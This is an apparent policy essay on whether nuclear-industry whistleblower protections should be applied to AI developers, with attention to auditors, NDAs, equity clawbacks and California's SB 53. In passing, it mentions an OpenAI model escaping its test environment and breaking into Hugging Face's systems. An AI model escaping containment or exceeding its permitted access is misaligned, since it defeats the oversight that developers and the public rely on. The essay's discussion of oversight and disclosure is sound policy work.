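A company could also pay for an independent survey of whether its safety staff feel free to raise concerns. The attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of employee reports in 2027, but these will combine reports from all the companies. Even separate counts for each company would be as hard to interpret as the NRC's allegation figures.

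### What the White House Accord adds

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The commitments include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. In the meantime, President Trump called them "morally binding."

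The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is unclear whether employees will be able to raise concerns confidentially with the teams or the auditors.

This matters because an auditor depends on what people are willing to say. An auditor who reads the report on the shortened test will find the word "completed", just as the valve's test record shows a pass. The researcher could correct that in a five-minute conversation, but he would need to know that he may speak to the auditor alone, and the company would need to promise not to treat the conversation as a leak. The January control standards would be a sensible place for that promise.

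The internal safety teams could also take employees' concerns, but the nuclear record gives some reason for caution. A team that reports to the executive in charge of releases would have the same conflict of interest as a concerns office under a plant manager. At Watts Bar, most of the concerns program's staff did not feel free to speak up.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear workers can usually compare what they see with a written limit. For example, a valve may have to open within a set number of seconds, and the test procedure describes how to check. AI researchers have few such agreed standards, so two competent people could honestly disagree about whether four days of testing was enough. Many AI concerns will be more like this kind of professional disagreement than a report of a broken part. Protection against retaliation still helps in these cases, but an investigator may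 not be able to decide which side is right.

The federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" test is one answer, because it doesn't require that a rule was broken. Sayidali and colleagues note that similar wording has protected federal employees for decades. They give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, and warned the government. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. But the test still requires specific evidence, and the researcher with six missing days of results doesn't have much.

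Trade secrets are another difficulty, because a report about a model's training is more likely than a report about a pump to reveal something a competitor could use. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a trade-off between protecting people who disclose important information and protecting companies' legitimate secrets, though it concludes that the federal bill handles this well and is better than California's law. Limiting who receives a report can reduce the conflict. SB 53 does this by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and requiring officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. Such limits are a good reason to protect reports to government more strongly than posts on social media. But Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

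AI companies can also threaten much more than a salary. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees of a private company often can't sell their shares unless the company arranges a sale, which gives it power over them even after they leave. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state that taking back equity counts as retaliation, because a court might treat the value of private shares as too speculative. Going public should weaken this power, because employees can eventually sell vested shares on the open market, but it does little to protect shares they have not yet earned.

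Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when a court would not enforce them. The Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reports partly because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In November, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered Google DeepMind staff who wanted to be released from theirs. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement after someone has made a protected report, but this would not help an employee who believes the agreement and says nothing. SB 53 is better here because it bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting.

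Some AI workers also depend on their employer for a visa, and a threat to their immigration status may frighten them more than losing a bonus. Gitau and colleagues want the law to cover such threats.

Finally, AI companies release models quickly. The NRC's allegation board normally meets within 30 days, which is reasonable for most faults at a plant that will run for decades, but by then an AI company may have released a model and started on the next one. Only a handful of people may understand a given test, and anonymous surveys work poorly for teams that small.

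### Should AI companies and Congress copy the model?

Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress should act before a disaster. They point to finance, where they say lawmakers always acted too late, passing one law after Enron collapsed and another after the 2008 crisis. The nuclear case also supports their argument. The law protecting nuclear workers dates from November 1978, less than five months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Its first version had serious gaps, and Congress took 14 years to close the main ones, so AI workers would benefit from a law based on the 1992 version.

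Koch's article argues instead that companies left to police themselves share what they like and hide the rest. Its main evidence is that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. If that is right, employees are one of the few independent sources of information the public has. The NRC relies on workers for a similar reason, even though it stations resident inspectors at the plants, which California does not do at AI companies.

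One argument against applying the nuclear model to AI companies is its cost. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A concerns office with two full-time investigators is a trivial expense for OpenAI but not for a company with 40 employees. The office may also spend much of its time on rumours, as Detroit Edison's did. This is a good argument for applying the full model only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does with its anonymous channel.

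A stronger objection is that the whistleblower provisions may not work well without the rest of the nuclear system. They would protect the researcher's job, but his report would go to officials who can't rerun his test or delay the release. Workers at Davis-Besse also reported a real problem to people who did not act on it. Congress could give a federal agency the staff and authority to act on such reports. A House bill from July 2026 would go part of the way by requiring audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). If Congress made those duties law and also passed Grassley's bill, an employee who saw a company mislead its auditors could report a federal violation and would no longer have to prove that the model was dangerous.

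A licence for AI developers would be a much bigger step, and the case for it depends on questions largely separate from whistleblowing, such as how dangerous the models are and whether a regulator could keep up with them. Companies can improve their own channels before those questions are settled. The researcher's employer could adopt a rule tomorrow that if anyone on a safety team objects to a release in writing, a senior person outside the product team must answer in writing before the model goes out. A weak objection would take little effort to answer, and if the company went ahead despite a strong one, it would at least have to name the person who made that decision.
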